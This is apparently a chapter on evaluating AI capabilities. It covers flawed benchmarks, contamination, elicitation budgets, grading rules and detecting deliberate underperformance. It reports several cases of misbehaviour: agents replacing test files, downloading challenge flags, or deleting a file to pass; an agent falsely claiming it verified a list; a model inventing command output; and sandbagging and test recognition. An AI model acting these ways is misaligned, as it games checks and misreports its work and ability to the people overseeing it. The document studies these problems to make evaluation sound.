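Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these definitions, 17 widely used agent benchmarks, and flaws that others had documented. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in the reporting of results. Eight lacked any acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

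τ-bench tests whether agents can serve airline and retail customers according to company rules. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

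A better success condition for the impossible requests would require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it cannot make the change. Subtracting 38 points from every other score would not correct the problem, because an agent that tries to help may make the forbidden change and fail tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. Dropping the impossible requests would leave part of the job untested, since the agent is supposed to refuse them.

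The errors varied widely in size. In SWE-Lancer, which tests software development, an agent could replace the files that contained the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. This does not mean that any ranked model had cheated. KernelBench, which tests the ability to write fast code for graphics processors, overstated correctness by 31 percentage points, while the errors in WebArena, which tests the ability to use websites, added at most 5.2 points.

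In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, the error lowered scores instead of raising them. Thirteen of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section no longer worked because the websites had changed, and one leading agent scored 28 points too low on that section. The number of flawed benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how far off any particular score is.

### Tasks that no model solves

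Developers of new benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail, so that later models have room to improve. This also favors broken tasks, since models fail those too. Suppose that 5% of candidate tasks are broken and unsolvable, and another 10% are sound but too hard for any current model. If the developers keep only the tasks that every model fails, a third of those tasks will be broken.

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, measured this in the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The record covers 1,081 proposed contributions, 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, with a logged cost of $105,933. On 125 tasks, no agent had an honest pass, meaning a pass in an ordinary run where nobody had asked it to cheat. The researchers sorted each of these tasks by the first rule it matched in an ordered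 list.

| Outcome | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The task author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure failure | Technical breakdowns cause at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 |
| Passable only by an exploit | A saved file shows that an agent defeated the grader | 4 |
| Certified unsolved | The author's solution passes in every recorded run, with at least one run | 78 |
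| Uncertified | The evidence does not show whether the task is solvable | 21 |

A score of zero is hard to interpret by itself. Two of the tasks would show 0% on a leaderboard, but for different reasons. Agents failed one in all 33 runs, although they had clearly worked at length and its author's solution passed. On the other, all 18 runs broke down for technical reasons before any agent had started on the problem.

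Overall, for 47 of the 125 tasks, the evidence did not support the conclusion that they were too hard for the agents. Of the 78 certified tasks, 53 rely on a single run of the author's solution, so the certified set is less secure than the label suggests. Requiring two runs would leave only 25. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that some failures on certified tasks may have come from setup problems instead of the intended difficulty. Some of their labels are also uncertain. On 53 disputed runs, the majority of their automatic judges agreed with the human label 41 times.

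The pass rate cannot identify broken tasks. Among the proposed tasks that the benchmark's reviewers rejected, agents passed ambiguous ones 17% of the time on average and ones with broken or unstable setups 18% of the time, rates that would be normal for tasks that are simply hard. Agents passed tasks whose graders were open to cheating 41% of the time on average, which also looks unremarkable.

The effect of impossible tasks depends on how the cut-off was set. If 5 of the 50 programs in the bug-fixing example were impossible to repair, removing them would leave 60 successes in 180 attempts, or 33%. The junior programmers would have failed the same five, so their baseline would rise from 28% to 31% and the verdict would not change. A cut-off based on an attacker's needs would not move, so leaving the impossible tasks in could cause the evaluator to miss a capability.

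### The correction of FrontierMath

Expert review does not reliably catch such faults. FrontierMath is a mostly private set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem when Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced the set in *FrontierMath*, but a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20.

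In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers had gone through them, Epoch released a second version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

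Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose for all models on the new version, while their ranking stayed similar. This is what we would expect if wrong reference answers had caused correct solutions from every model to be marked as failures. Someone using the old version to compare models would have lost little, but someone comparing a score with a fixed cut-off might have concluded that a capability was absent when it was present.

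It is unclear why the early estimate was so far off. One likely reason is that solving a problem can take an expert hours or days, so a reviewer is more likely to read the argument by the problem's author than to solve the problem independently. By 2026, models could attempt every problem, and a model's answer that differed from the author's was a reason to recheck the problem. This method may still miss an error if the model makes the same mistake as the author.

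### Contamination

A sound task is a poor test if it is contaminated, meaning that the task or its answer was in the model's training data. Suppose that 5 of the 50 programs came from a public website that also showed the repaired versions, and that the model reproduced those repairs in all 20 of its attempts on them. It would then have succeeded in only 40 of the other 180 attempts, or 22%, which is well below the cut-off.

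Contamination is common. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit in which Llama 2, an older Meta model, showed significant contamination on over 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Another study found contamination of up to 91.8% across popular multilingual benchmarks. These figures measure how much of a test had leaked, not how many points a model gained as a result. People also copy new benchmarks into code repositories and discussion forums, which developers then collect as training data for later models.

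How much it matters that a model has already seen a task depends on the capability being claimed. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a program with a security flaw that the model has to find and use. If the task was in the training data, a pass may show that the model can exploit a known flaw, but not that it can discover a new one. Switching off internet access stops the model from looking up the flaw, but makes the test less realistic because real attackers have internet access.

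Evaluators have several ways to detect contamination. A developer can search the training data for long passages that match the tasks, but this misses paraphrases. Outsiders rarely have access to the data, but they can check whether a model assigns a much higher probability to the exact wording of a task than to an equivalent rewording, or whether it can reproduce the rest of a task's text from the first few words. These methods may show that the model has seen the text, but not that this helped it succeed.

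The record of an attempt sometimes shows that a model got the right answer without doing the task. Gekker and colleagues describe a security exercise in which the model had to extract hidden text from a file. The model wrote a command and its correct result without running anything, then submitted the right answer.

Evaluators can also compare scores on exposed and unexposed tasks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier of the original version, while Epoch withholds the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI's models had benefited from that access, they should have done better on the 28. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

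This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison is weak. With so few problems, even a 30-point gap was not statistically significant, so a modest benefit from contamination could easily go unnoticed.

### What private, fresh and altered tasks cost

Keeping tasks private slows leakage, but fewer people can then find mistakes in them. FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected for a year and a half. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the tasks and grading software and also taking measures against contamination, though these aims conflict. Epoch compromises by publishing a few examples and withholding the rest, so outsiders can inspect the format but have to trust the evaluator about most of the content.

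Fresh tasks take a lot of work to write, and they do not stay fresh. Over 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. Each new batch also needs its own checks, and models may score lower on it only because the tasks are harder. Epoch AI has another collection of problems that no mathematician has solved, so contamination with the answers is impossible at the start. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch retires each of these problems once someone solves it and does not report percentage scores for individual systems.

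Altering existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. The evaluator might rename everything in the timesheet program, change the times and move the fault to another function. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the changes are sufficient when recognising the original would be harder than solving the new task, though they admit this is hard to establish. Models can sometimes recognise the original despite random changes to names and numbers.

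A drop in the score after such changes may mean that the model had memorised the original task, or that the new version is harder. Gekker and colleagues note that code style or irrelevant information can alter success rates considerably. Giving both versions to people who have seen neither would help to separate the two explanations.

### Checks before use

The first check is to run a reference solution, usually the task author's own, in the same environment and through the same grader that will be used for the model. If it fails, the task, the environment or the grader needs repair. Running it several times can expose unstable tests, and running it again before each later evaluation can catch changes like those that broke OSWorld's browser tasks. A pass shows only that one solution works, so a second, independently written solution helps to reveal a grader that accepts only the author's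 approach.

The task's author knows things that the instructions may have left out. Someone who has not seen the solution should therefore attempt the task with only the information and tools that the model will get. In the timesheet task, this person would soon ask about the rule on unpaid breaks. If the solver fails, the task may be flawed, or the solver may not be skilled enough. When tasks take days, the evaluator may be able to check only a sample, which should include the tasks that every model fails.

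A do-nothing agent takes almost no effort to run. In the bug-fixing example, the evaluator submits all 50 programs unrepaired, and every one should fail. Other trivial strategies are worth trying too. In τ-bench, an agent that copied the entire database into its reply would pass another 2% of the airline tasks, because the grader only checked whether the right text appeared somewhere in the answer.

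Finally, the evaluator should search for shortcuts. One way is to tell agents to pass by any available route, as in the 4,668 runs that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues drew on. Unusual results in a pilot can also point to a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues advise suspecting one when agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, and suspecting an impossible task when agents keep failing an easy one. While improving CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, they noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack. The agents were supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server, but they could reach the server directly. Closing that route lowered the agents' success rate by 10%.

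A search of this kind will not find everything, so evaluators also need to check how the model solved the tasks it passed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently using a 2011 paper that the problem's author had not known about. The paper made much of the intended work unnecessary. Epoch allows models to look up mathematical papers, so the solution broke no rule, but the problem was easier than its rating. In such a case the evaluator can keep the positive grade and lower the difficulty rating. If a model instead copied the answer from a leftover file, the evaluator has to remove the file and run the task again.

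## Running the model so that a failure is informative

If the model repairs the timesheet program without taking a shortcut, it can repair at least that program. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a missing capability, a small budget, a broken tool or a refusal. The less often a capable model would fail under the same conditions, the stronger the evidence that the capability is missing.

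Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability, and that a model without it would always fail the test. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that this model has the capability from 50% to about 5%. If poor tools would make a capable model fail 60% of the time, the same failure lowers it only to 37.5%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model could not complete a simulated attack on a network with industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the network.

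### What a shortfall looks like in the transcripts

Guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. Spurious failures have little to do with capability, and one small fix removes them on almost any task. For example, software may cut off the end of the instructions. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix for one task may worsen performance on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

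Most of the signs below come from METR's lists, arranged here by the choice that the evaluator would need to revisit.

| Choice | Signs of a shortfall in the transcripts |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The model waits for approval that nobody will give, leaves part of the work for a human, or uses the wrong answer format |
| Tools | The model tries to use a tool it does not have, or its browser leaves out the part of a page that it needs |
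| Agent software | The instructions arrive incomplete, or a summary of earlier work omits something the model needs later |
| Time and token budget | The run stops while the model is still making progress, or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of the budget left |
| Number of attempts | Results on the same task vary widely between attempts |
| Fine-tuning (further training on examples) | The same unhelpful habit recurs across tasks, and a person with no expertise in the subject could spot it |
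| A version trained not to refuse | The ordinary version declines on ethical grounds, or wrongly claims that it cannot do something |

METR recommends finding and fixing these problems on a separate development set before running the evaluation set. If the evaluator instead tuned the prompt on the 50 programs, the prompt might suit only those programs. A much higher score on the development set than on the evaluation set suggests this kind of overfitting. On the evaluation set, the evaluator fixes any remaining spurious failures and leaves the real ones. METR warns that the choice of which runs to exclude or repeat should not lower the total score.

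The model's 40 requests for more information, discussed earlier, would count as spurious failures. Telling the model in the prompt that nobody will answer questions might prevent these requests. If it then repaired 15 of the 40 programs it had asked about, its success rate would rise from 30% to 37.5%.

METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories work as expected. The distinction between a real failure and a trade-off is particularly uncertain, since better software may later fix what looked like a limit of the model.

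### How much a larger budget changes the score

Evaluators usually limit an attempt by tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, so 200 attempts would cost about $2,000.

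*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work beyond cybersecurity by running six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, all with the same agent software. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and five times with only confirmation that the answer had been saved. When the transcript grew too long for a model to process at once, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary.

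They recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, which gives the score at every smaller budget as well:

S(t) = (number of attempts that succeed within t tokens) / (total number of attempts)

Suppose the bug-fixing evaluation allowed 4 million tokens per attempt, and that 44 of the 60 successes came within 1 million tokens and 54 within 2 million. The success rate would be 22% at 1 million, 27% at 2 million and 30% at 4 million. With the cut-off at 28%, the evaluator would find the capability absent at the two smaller budgets and present at the largest. The rates for the smaller budgets are estimates, because a model that knows it has fewer tokens might work differently.

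The measured gains varied greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
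| HealthBench (Hard) | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain differed widely between models. The gains in software engineering are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but it measures that gain from a baseline of 1 million tokens instead of the usual budget.

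An evaluator can judge whether a budget is large enough by checking whether the score is still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), which converts it into points per tenfold increase. They count anything below 1 point as weak growth. In the bug-fixing example, the last doubling added 3 points, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the evaluation stopped too early to show the model's best performance.

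Reaching the token limit is a less reliable sign that a larger budget would have helped. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but substantially increasing the budget barely improved its success rate. The model was probably using most of those tokens on approaches that would not work.

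A model can also stop far too soon. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an agent that concluded that a workload of millions of items contained only 49. It answered those 49 and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. In 39 of the experiment's 60 runs, the agent declared that it had finished. The researchers reran the other 21 without stopping them at the budget limit, and some of the agents improved substantially. More tokens would not have helped the agent that miscounted, but an instruction to check its work might have.

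A limit that suits most models can be too low to show what another model can do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models stopped improving on the same hacking challenges after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. But on a test of defensive investigation, the agents that spent the most did not always score highest.

### More attempts, better software and fine-tuning

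An evaluator can use extra budget to let the model submit more answers within an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that this raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. This feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit works, but less so for someone relying on the model's medical advice.

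Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit for many uses, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A user who received several different answers would still have to pick the right one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

Instead of making one long attempt, evaluators can split the same budget between independent attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts produced at least one success on 61% of questions, compared with 42% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath the average difference was only 3 points, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. All four kept improving as the budget grew, but with diminishing returns, and at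 large budgets fresh attempts added more than continuing the old one. Evaluators therefore need to try both approaches if an attacker could use either.

Better agent software can improve results much more than a bigger budget, as CORE-Bench's jump from 42% to 78% showed. Fine-tuning can help too. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) compared Qwen3-14B, an open model, with a version fine-tuned for cybersecurity. Fine-tuning raised the share of hacking challenges solved from 2.0% to 7.7% with one attempt, and from 3.0% to 9.6% with two.

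When fine-tuning improves a model's score, evaluators have difficulty telling how much of the gain comes from ability the model already had and how much from new skills. The distinction may not matter if anyone can download the model's parameters, because an attacker could do the same training. But if the model is available only through a company's website, fine-tuning might produce a capability that no user can reach.

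Outside evaluators cannot always use these methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside groups, including AISI, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can only send prompts to the public version may mistake the effect of a safety filter for a limit of the model. Access to a version trained not to refuse removes much of that problem, and access to the model's written reasoning helps evaluators tell refusals from real limits.

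### Allowing for later improvement

A model may become more capable after the evaluation, even if nobody changes its parameters, because users find better prompts, write better agent software or spend more on each task. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that researchers have sometimes brought out hidden capabilities long after a model's release. An evaluator who wants a verdict to remain valid therefore adds a safety margin to the score or lowers the cut-off.

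To estimate the margin, researchers measure how much such improvements raised the scores of earlier models. METR measured how much OpenAI's further training over time improved agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, using a mixed set of fairly easy tasks. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* instead expresses an improvement as the increase in training computation that would have the same effect. If better software improves a model as much as five times the training computation would, the compute-equivalent gain is five. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found compute-equivalent gains of between five and twenty.

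Suppose comparable models gained 4 to 12 points on the bug-fixing tasks in the year after their release. With similar gains, a new model that scores 20% would reach 24% to 32%, a range that includes the 28% cut-off. The evaluator could call the capability absent today but not promise that it would stay absent for a year.

This calculation assumes that the new model will improve about as much as the old ones did, which may be wrong. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra computation. It measured how long a cybersecurity task could take a skilled human before a model's chance of success fell below 80%. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate for current frontier models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A margin based on older models could therefore be too small.

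A new method may also raise scores far more than previous ones did, making the margin too small. But a margin based on a model released with poor software would be too large for a model that its developer had already tuned carefully. A margin is more credible if the evaluator later checks it against what users achieved, as METR recommends.

### Deliberate underperformance and recognition of tests

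All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can when given the chance. Sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on an evaluation, violates this assumption. A developer might cause it to avoid restrictions on a dangerous model, or a model might do it because a high score would lead to consequences that conflict with its goals. In either case, the grader would correctly mark the outputs as failures, but the evaluation could miss a capability the model has.

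To underperform only on tests, a model has to distinguish them from ordinary use. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which models showed awareness that they were being evaluated and behaved differently because of it. Recognising a test does not prove that a model is holding back. It might treat a simulated company as a puzzle and try harder, or conclude that the target is fake and stop. An evaluator can look for comments about testing in the model's written reasoning and repeat some tasks in a more realistic setting. A large difference in results would make the original failures less reliable as evidence that the model lacks the capability, though the realistic version may also differ in difficulty.

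*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) tests for underperformance by adding random noise to a model's parameters. The noise should make an ordinary model perform worse, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever is holding the score down before it destroys the capability.

The researchers tried about 100 noise levels with five random patterns and calculated an improvement ratio, φ = m/b, where m is the best score with noise and b is the score without it. φ ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models performing normally and from 1.18 to 10.3 for underperforming models. Some of the normal models' values exceeded 1 because picking the best of many noisy results favours lucky ones. A simple classifier based on φ separated the two groups with 96.2% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

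The researchers had made most of these models underperform, but Mistral Large scored lower in one setting without any instruction to do so. Adding noise raised its score by about 52% in that setting, compared with 7.5% in a control setting, although each figure comes from a single measurement. The method requires permission to alter the model's parameters, and a model whose score does not rise could still be sandbagging.

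Taylor and colleagues set up a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and another team tried to identify which ones. Without training the models, the second team classified one of the five correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and labeled all three normal models as sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

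Training worked better for restoring performance than for detecting sandbagging. A single correct demonstration of the evaluation task was enough training to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do may not need to know why the score rose, since the higher score is the relevant one whether the cause was sandbagging or an unfamiliar task format.

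The result covers only a few models, and only tasks with clear correct answers. Taylor and colleagues caution that performance may be easier to restore in models deliberately prepared to show the behaviour than in models that developed it on their own. Training on tasks other than the one being evaluated did not restore performance.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when training should remove underperformance. The model has to underperform on the training examples as well as on the test, and the training has to penalise it for doing so. Training on human demonstrations may not penalise underperformance if the model's best approach differs from the human one. On one research benchmark, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to copy people might have made them worse.

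### Can an evaluation ever show that a capability is absent?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when it fails, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they elicited its best performance, and new software or training could turn the failure into a success. They cite the test of memory attacks mentioned earlier, where better agent software alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, and several attempts raised it to 100%.

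They add that a model may have some of the skills needed for a dangerous task and learn the rest from information in its prompt. A model that fails at each part separately could then still succeed at the whole. This is a good objection to any claim that a model could never do something, but failure after months of varied elicitation is still stronger evidence that a capability is absent than failure on a single prompt.

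Redwood Research replies by limiting the claim to particular people in a deployment that does not change. An evaluator then only needs to get performance at least as good as those people could, rather than the best possible. For example, a team of 100 full-time specialists probably has more labour and skill than the lone terrorists it represents. If the team cannot get a model to help with an attack, the terrorists probably cannot either. But no team can represent the whole machine learning community, so evaluators have to repeat the evaluation as methods improve.

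A commenter on *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* considers strict guarantees unattainable but probabilistic predictions achievable. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives an example of a probabilistic bound, with 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task in a manipulation test. To establish this, an evaluator would need thousands of attempts per task, even if none succeeded. The bound would also cover only the prompts, tools and budget used in those attempts, so the evaluator would need a separate argument that an attacker could not do much better.

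According to *Safety Cases* (2024), that argument requires specialists to identify the ways someone could cause harm and choose test tasks that a model would have to manage first. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, and there must be reason to think that the fine-tuning brings out the relevant capabilities. The model must also remain incapable as people modify it during deployment. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends listing defeaters, which are specific reasons why the evidence might not support the claim, such as a larger attacker budget.

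The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could assess misuse if evaluators outperformed attackers, but they think current evaluations fall short. They are more pessimistic about AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator had found. Limiting the claim to a specified human attacker does not address that concern.

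It is also unclear how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests matching the effort of a motivated attacker, but acknowledges that some further improvement will always be possible. It would be safer to do more than any likely attacker, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. For the bug-fixing model, a defensible finding that the capability is absent would specify the version tested, the software, the 4 million tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, any fine-tuning and the date, and it would not cover someone with ten times the budget.

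## Classifying each output as positive or negative

The bug-fixing model produces 200 changed programs, and the grader must mark each one positive or negative. The marks depend on what the success condition checks and how the evaluator treats unforeseen outputs, such as a refusal or a crash. Changing either can move the model's score across the 28% cut-off, even if its outputs stay the same.

### What each success condition can miss

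Exact match compares the model's answer with a stored one. It takes few resources and gives the same grade every time, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the format differs. It can also pass a system that hasn't done the task. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which the AI system had to output the same content as a file. The system deleted the file, output an empty string and got a nearly perfect score.

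Multiple choice avoids disputes about format, but random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, gives the same credit for a correct answer whether the model guessed, eliminated the wrong options or understood the subject. All-or-nothing scoring can also be too harsh. Some cybersecurity questions ask what a procedure would output, and a model that works through 90% of it correctly but makes a mistake on the last step scores zero.

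Many hacking exercises hide a string, called a flag, on the target system and count the task as solved when the model submits it. A flag is hard to guess, but a model can sometimes get it without hacking the system. CAISI caught GPT-5 downloading a flag from an online write-up of the challenge. According to NIST, CAISI's reviewers found three such passes by GPT-5 on 40 Cybench tasks, one by OpenAI's o3 and none by the other models. NIST reports that CAISI's lower bound for successes due to cheating was 0.3% of its Cybench logs. That is too small to affect most verdicts.

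Unit tests run the model's program on chosen inputs and check the results. They can accept correct solutions written in different ways, but they can also reject correct programs and accept faulty ones, as they did with the timesheet repairs. R&D World reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the subset of problems it audited.

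Checking the final state of the environment suits tasks with many valid solutions, but it doesn't show whether the agent used a valid one. In CVE-Bench, for example, an agent has to attack a web application through a particular known vulnerability, but it could cause the required damage by flooding the server with traffic instead. According to NIST, CAISI now tells models that such an attempt counts as a failure.

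No program can fully check a research plan or a laboratory protocol. A rubric awards points for separate items, which makes graders more consistent, but it leaves out anything the items don't cover. An expert who judges the whole output can notice mistakes or good solutions that nobody foresaw. However, experts are slow, and some are stricter than others. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that two of them independently labelled 39 recorded runs, and that the same person was harsher every time they disagreed.

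A model used as a judge can read thousands of outputs, but like a human grader in a hurry, it may accept a confident claim that the record contradicts. In one run that Luo and colleagues examined, an agent received only the opening words of a list of artworks from a web page. It still stated that a work was number 17 on the list and that it had verified everything, and the benchmark gave the agent full credit.

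### From a graded score to a positive or negative

To turn a rubric score into a classification, the evaluator has to set a pass mark. An output with 7 points out of 10 is positive at a pass mark of 6 and negative at a pass mark of 8. Suppose an expert scores all 200 repairs and gives 70 at least 6 points and 44 at least 8. The success rate is 35% with a pass mark of 6, which is above the 28% cut-off, and 22% with a pass mark of 8, which is below it.

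The pass mark applies to each output, while the cut-off applies to the model's success rate and should be based on the same pass mark. If the junior programmers' repairs had to pass every unit test, their 28% success rate can't be used as a cut-off for model repairs that only needed 6 points. The programmers' repairs would have to be graded with the same rubric.

A total score can also hide a failure on an important item. A repair might earn 7 points for a correct diagnosis, clear code and good comments, and still return the wrong hours. Evaluators can prevent this by making some items compulsory. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) sorts a grader's checks into critical checks on the work itself, process checks on rules about method, and administrative checks on packaging. The most serious failed check decides the result, so a wrong answer cannot be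 classified as a formatting error.

Whether partial credit counts as success can change many results. The graders of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, were rerun on saved outputs, with only complete success accepted as a pass. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 38 of the 97 results differed from the recorded score. In 34 of these, the benchmark had given partial credit, so the difference was about the pass mark. Only the other four were about whether the model had succeeded or failed.

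Whether a partial solution should count depends on who would use it. Gekker and colleagues suggest an all-or-nothing score when the concern is a model acting alone, and an average over subtasks when the concern is a model helping a person with particular steps. For example, a model that breaks into a network but gets no further has not completed the attack, but it may have done the one step that a human attacker could not.

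### Doubtful outputs

Some outputs fit neither label. The evaluator can treat such an output as no observation, counting it as neither an attempt nor a success, ideally until a repeat attempt replaces it. The table shows how the treatment depends on which of two claims the evaluator is testing: that the bug-fixing model can repair unfamiliar programs when it has good tools and prompts, or that a product built on it will repair them in ordinary use.

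| Output | What the model can do at its best | What the product does in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No observation | Negative |
| Right work, wrong format | Positive | Negative if the instructions gave the format |
| Crash outside the model | No observation | Negative if the product would crash too |
| Exhausted budget | Negative for that budget | Negative |
| Partial solution | Negative, unless the claim covers the finished part | Negative, unless the finished part is useful alone |
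| Lucky guess | Negative if the record shows a guess | Positive, since the user has a working repair |
| Memorised answer | No observation | Positive if users will bring the same bugs |
| Success by a forbidden route | Negative, followed by a repeat with the route closed | Negative |

When a model refuses a task, it is best to repeat the task with a version that does not refuse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version as well as the final one, presumably for this purpose. Evaluators without such access should report the number of refusals separately. If the claim is about a product's safeguards, refusals are what the evaluator wants to measure.

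Sediqin and colleagues illustrate formatting errors with an agent that computes the right values but saves them in "result.csv" when the grader expects "results.csv". They would credit the work if the instructions didn't specify the filename, and fail it otherwise. Failing it seems right for a product whose output feeds other software, but too strict for a dangerous capability, since any human user can rename a file. In practice, every output that might have qualified for this correction also contained wrong values.

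Attempts that exhaust their token budget should usually stay in the count. If 20 of the 140 negative outputs in the example came from attempts that hit the 4-million-token limit, leaving them out would raise the success rate from 30% to 33%, mostly because long attempts tend to be at hard tasks.

It is hard to tell from a single output whether a model passed by luck. Sediqin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Its passes on the other 12 were not necessarily luck, because a model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would pass all five only about a third of the time. A record of the model guessing, such as by trying every option in turn, is better evidence of luck.

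If the model has memorised the answer to a task, the evaluator should drop the whole task, not just the output, and recalculate the baseline without it.

### Failures of the model and failures of its software

Crashes are harder to classify, because a model and the software around it often fail together. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) analysed 52,168 runs and recorded separately whether the agent did the task and whether the run completed validly, meaning that it ended normally and left something the grader could read.

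MiniMax M3, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, averaged 36 points out of 100 on AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents pick suitable skills and hand over finished files. Only a little over a third of the runs completed validly, and those averaged about 95. Excluding the other runs would make a poor agent look excellent. Excluding a run is fair if the evaluator's network failed, but not if the agent never stopped or handed over no file, because then the agent failed at part of the job.

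A run can also do the work and then crash. On ClawMark, a benchmark of workflows that last several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 gave these results in four scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Runs that completed validly | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12 |
| Pi CLI | 99% | 12 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 59 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70 |

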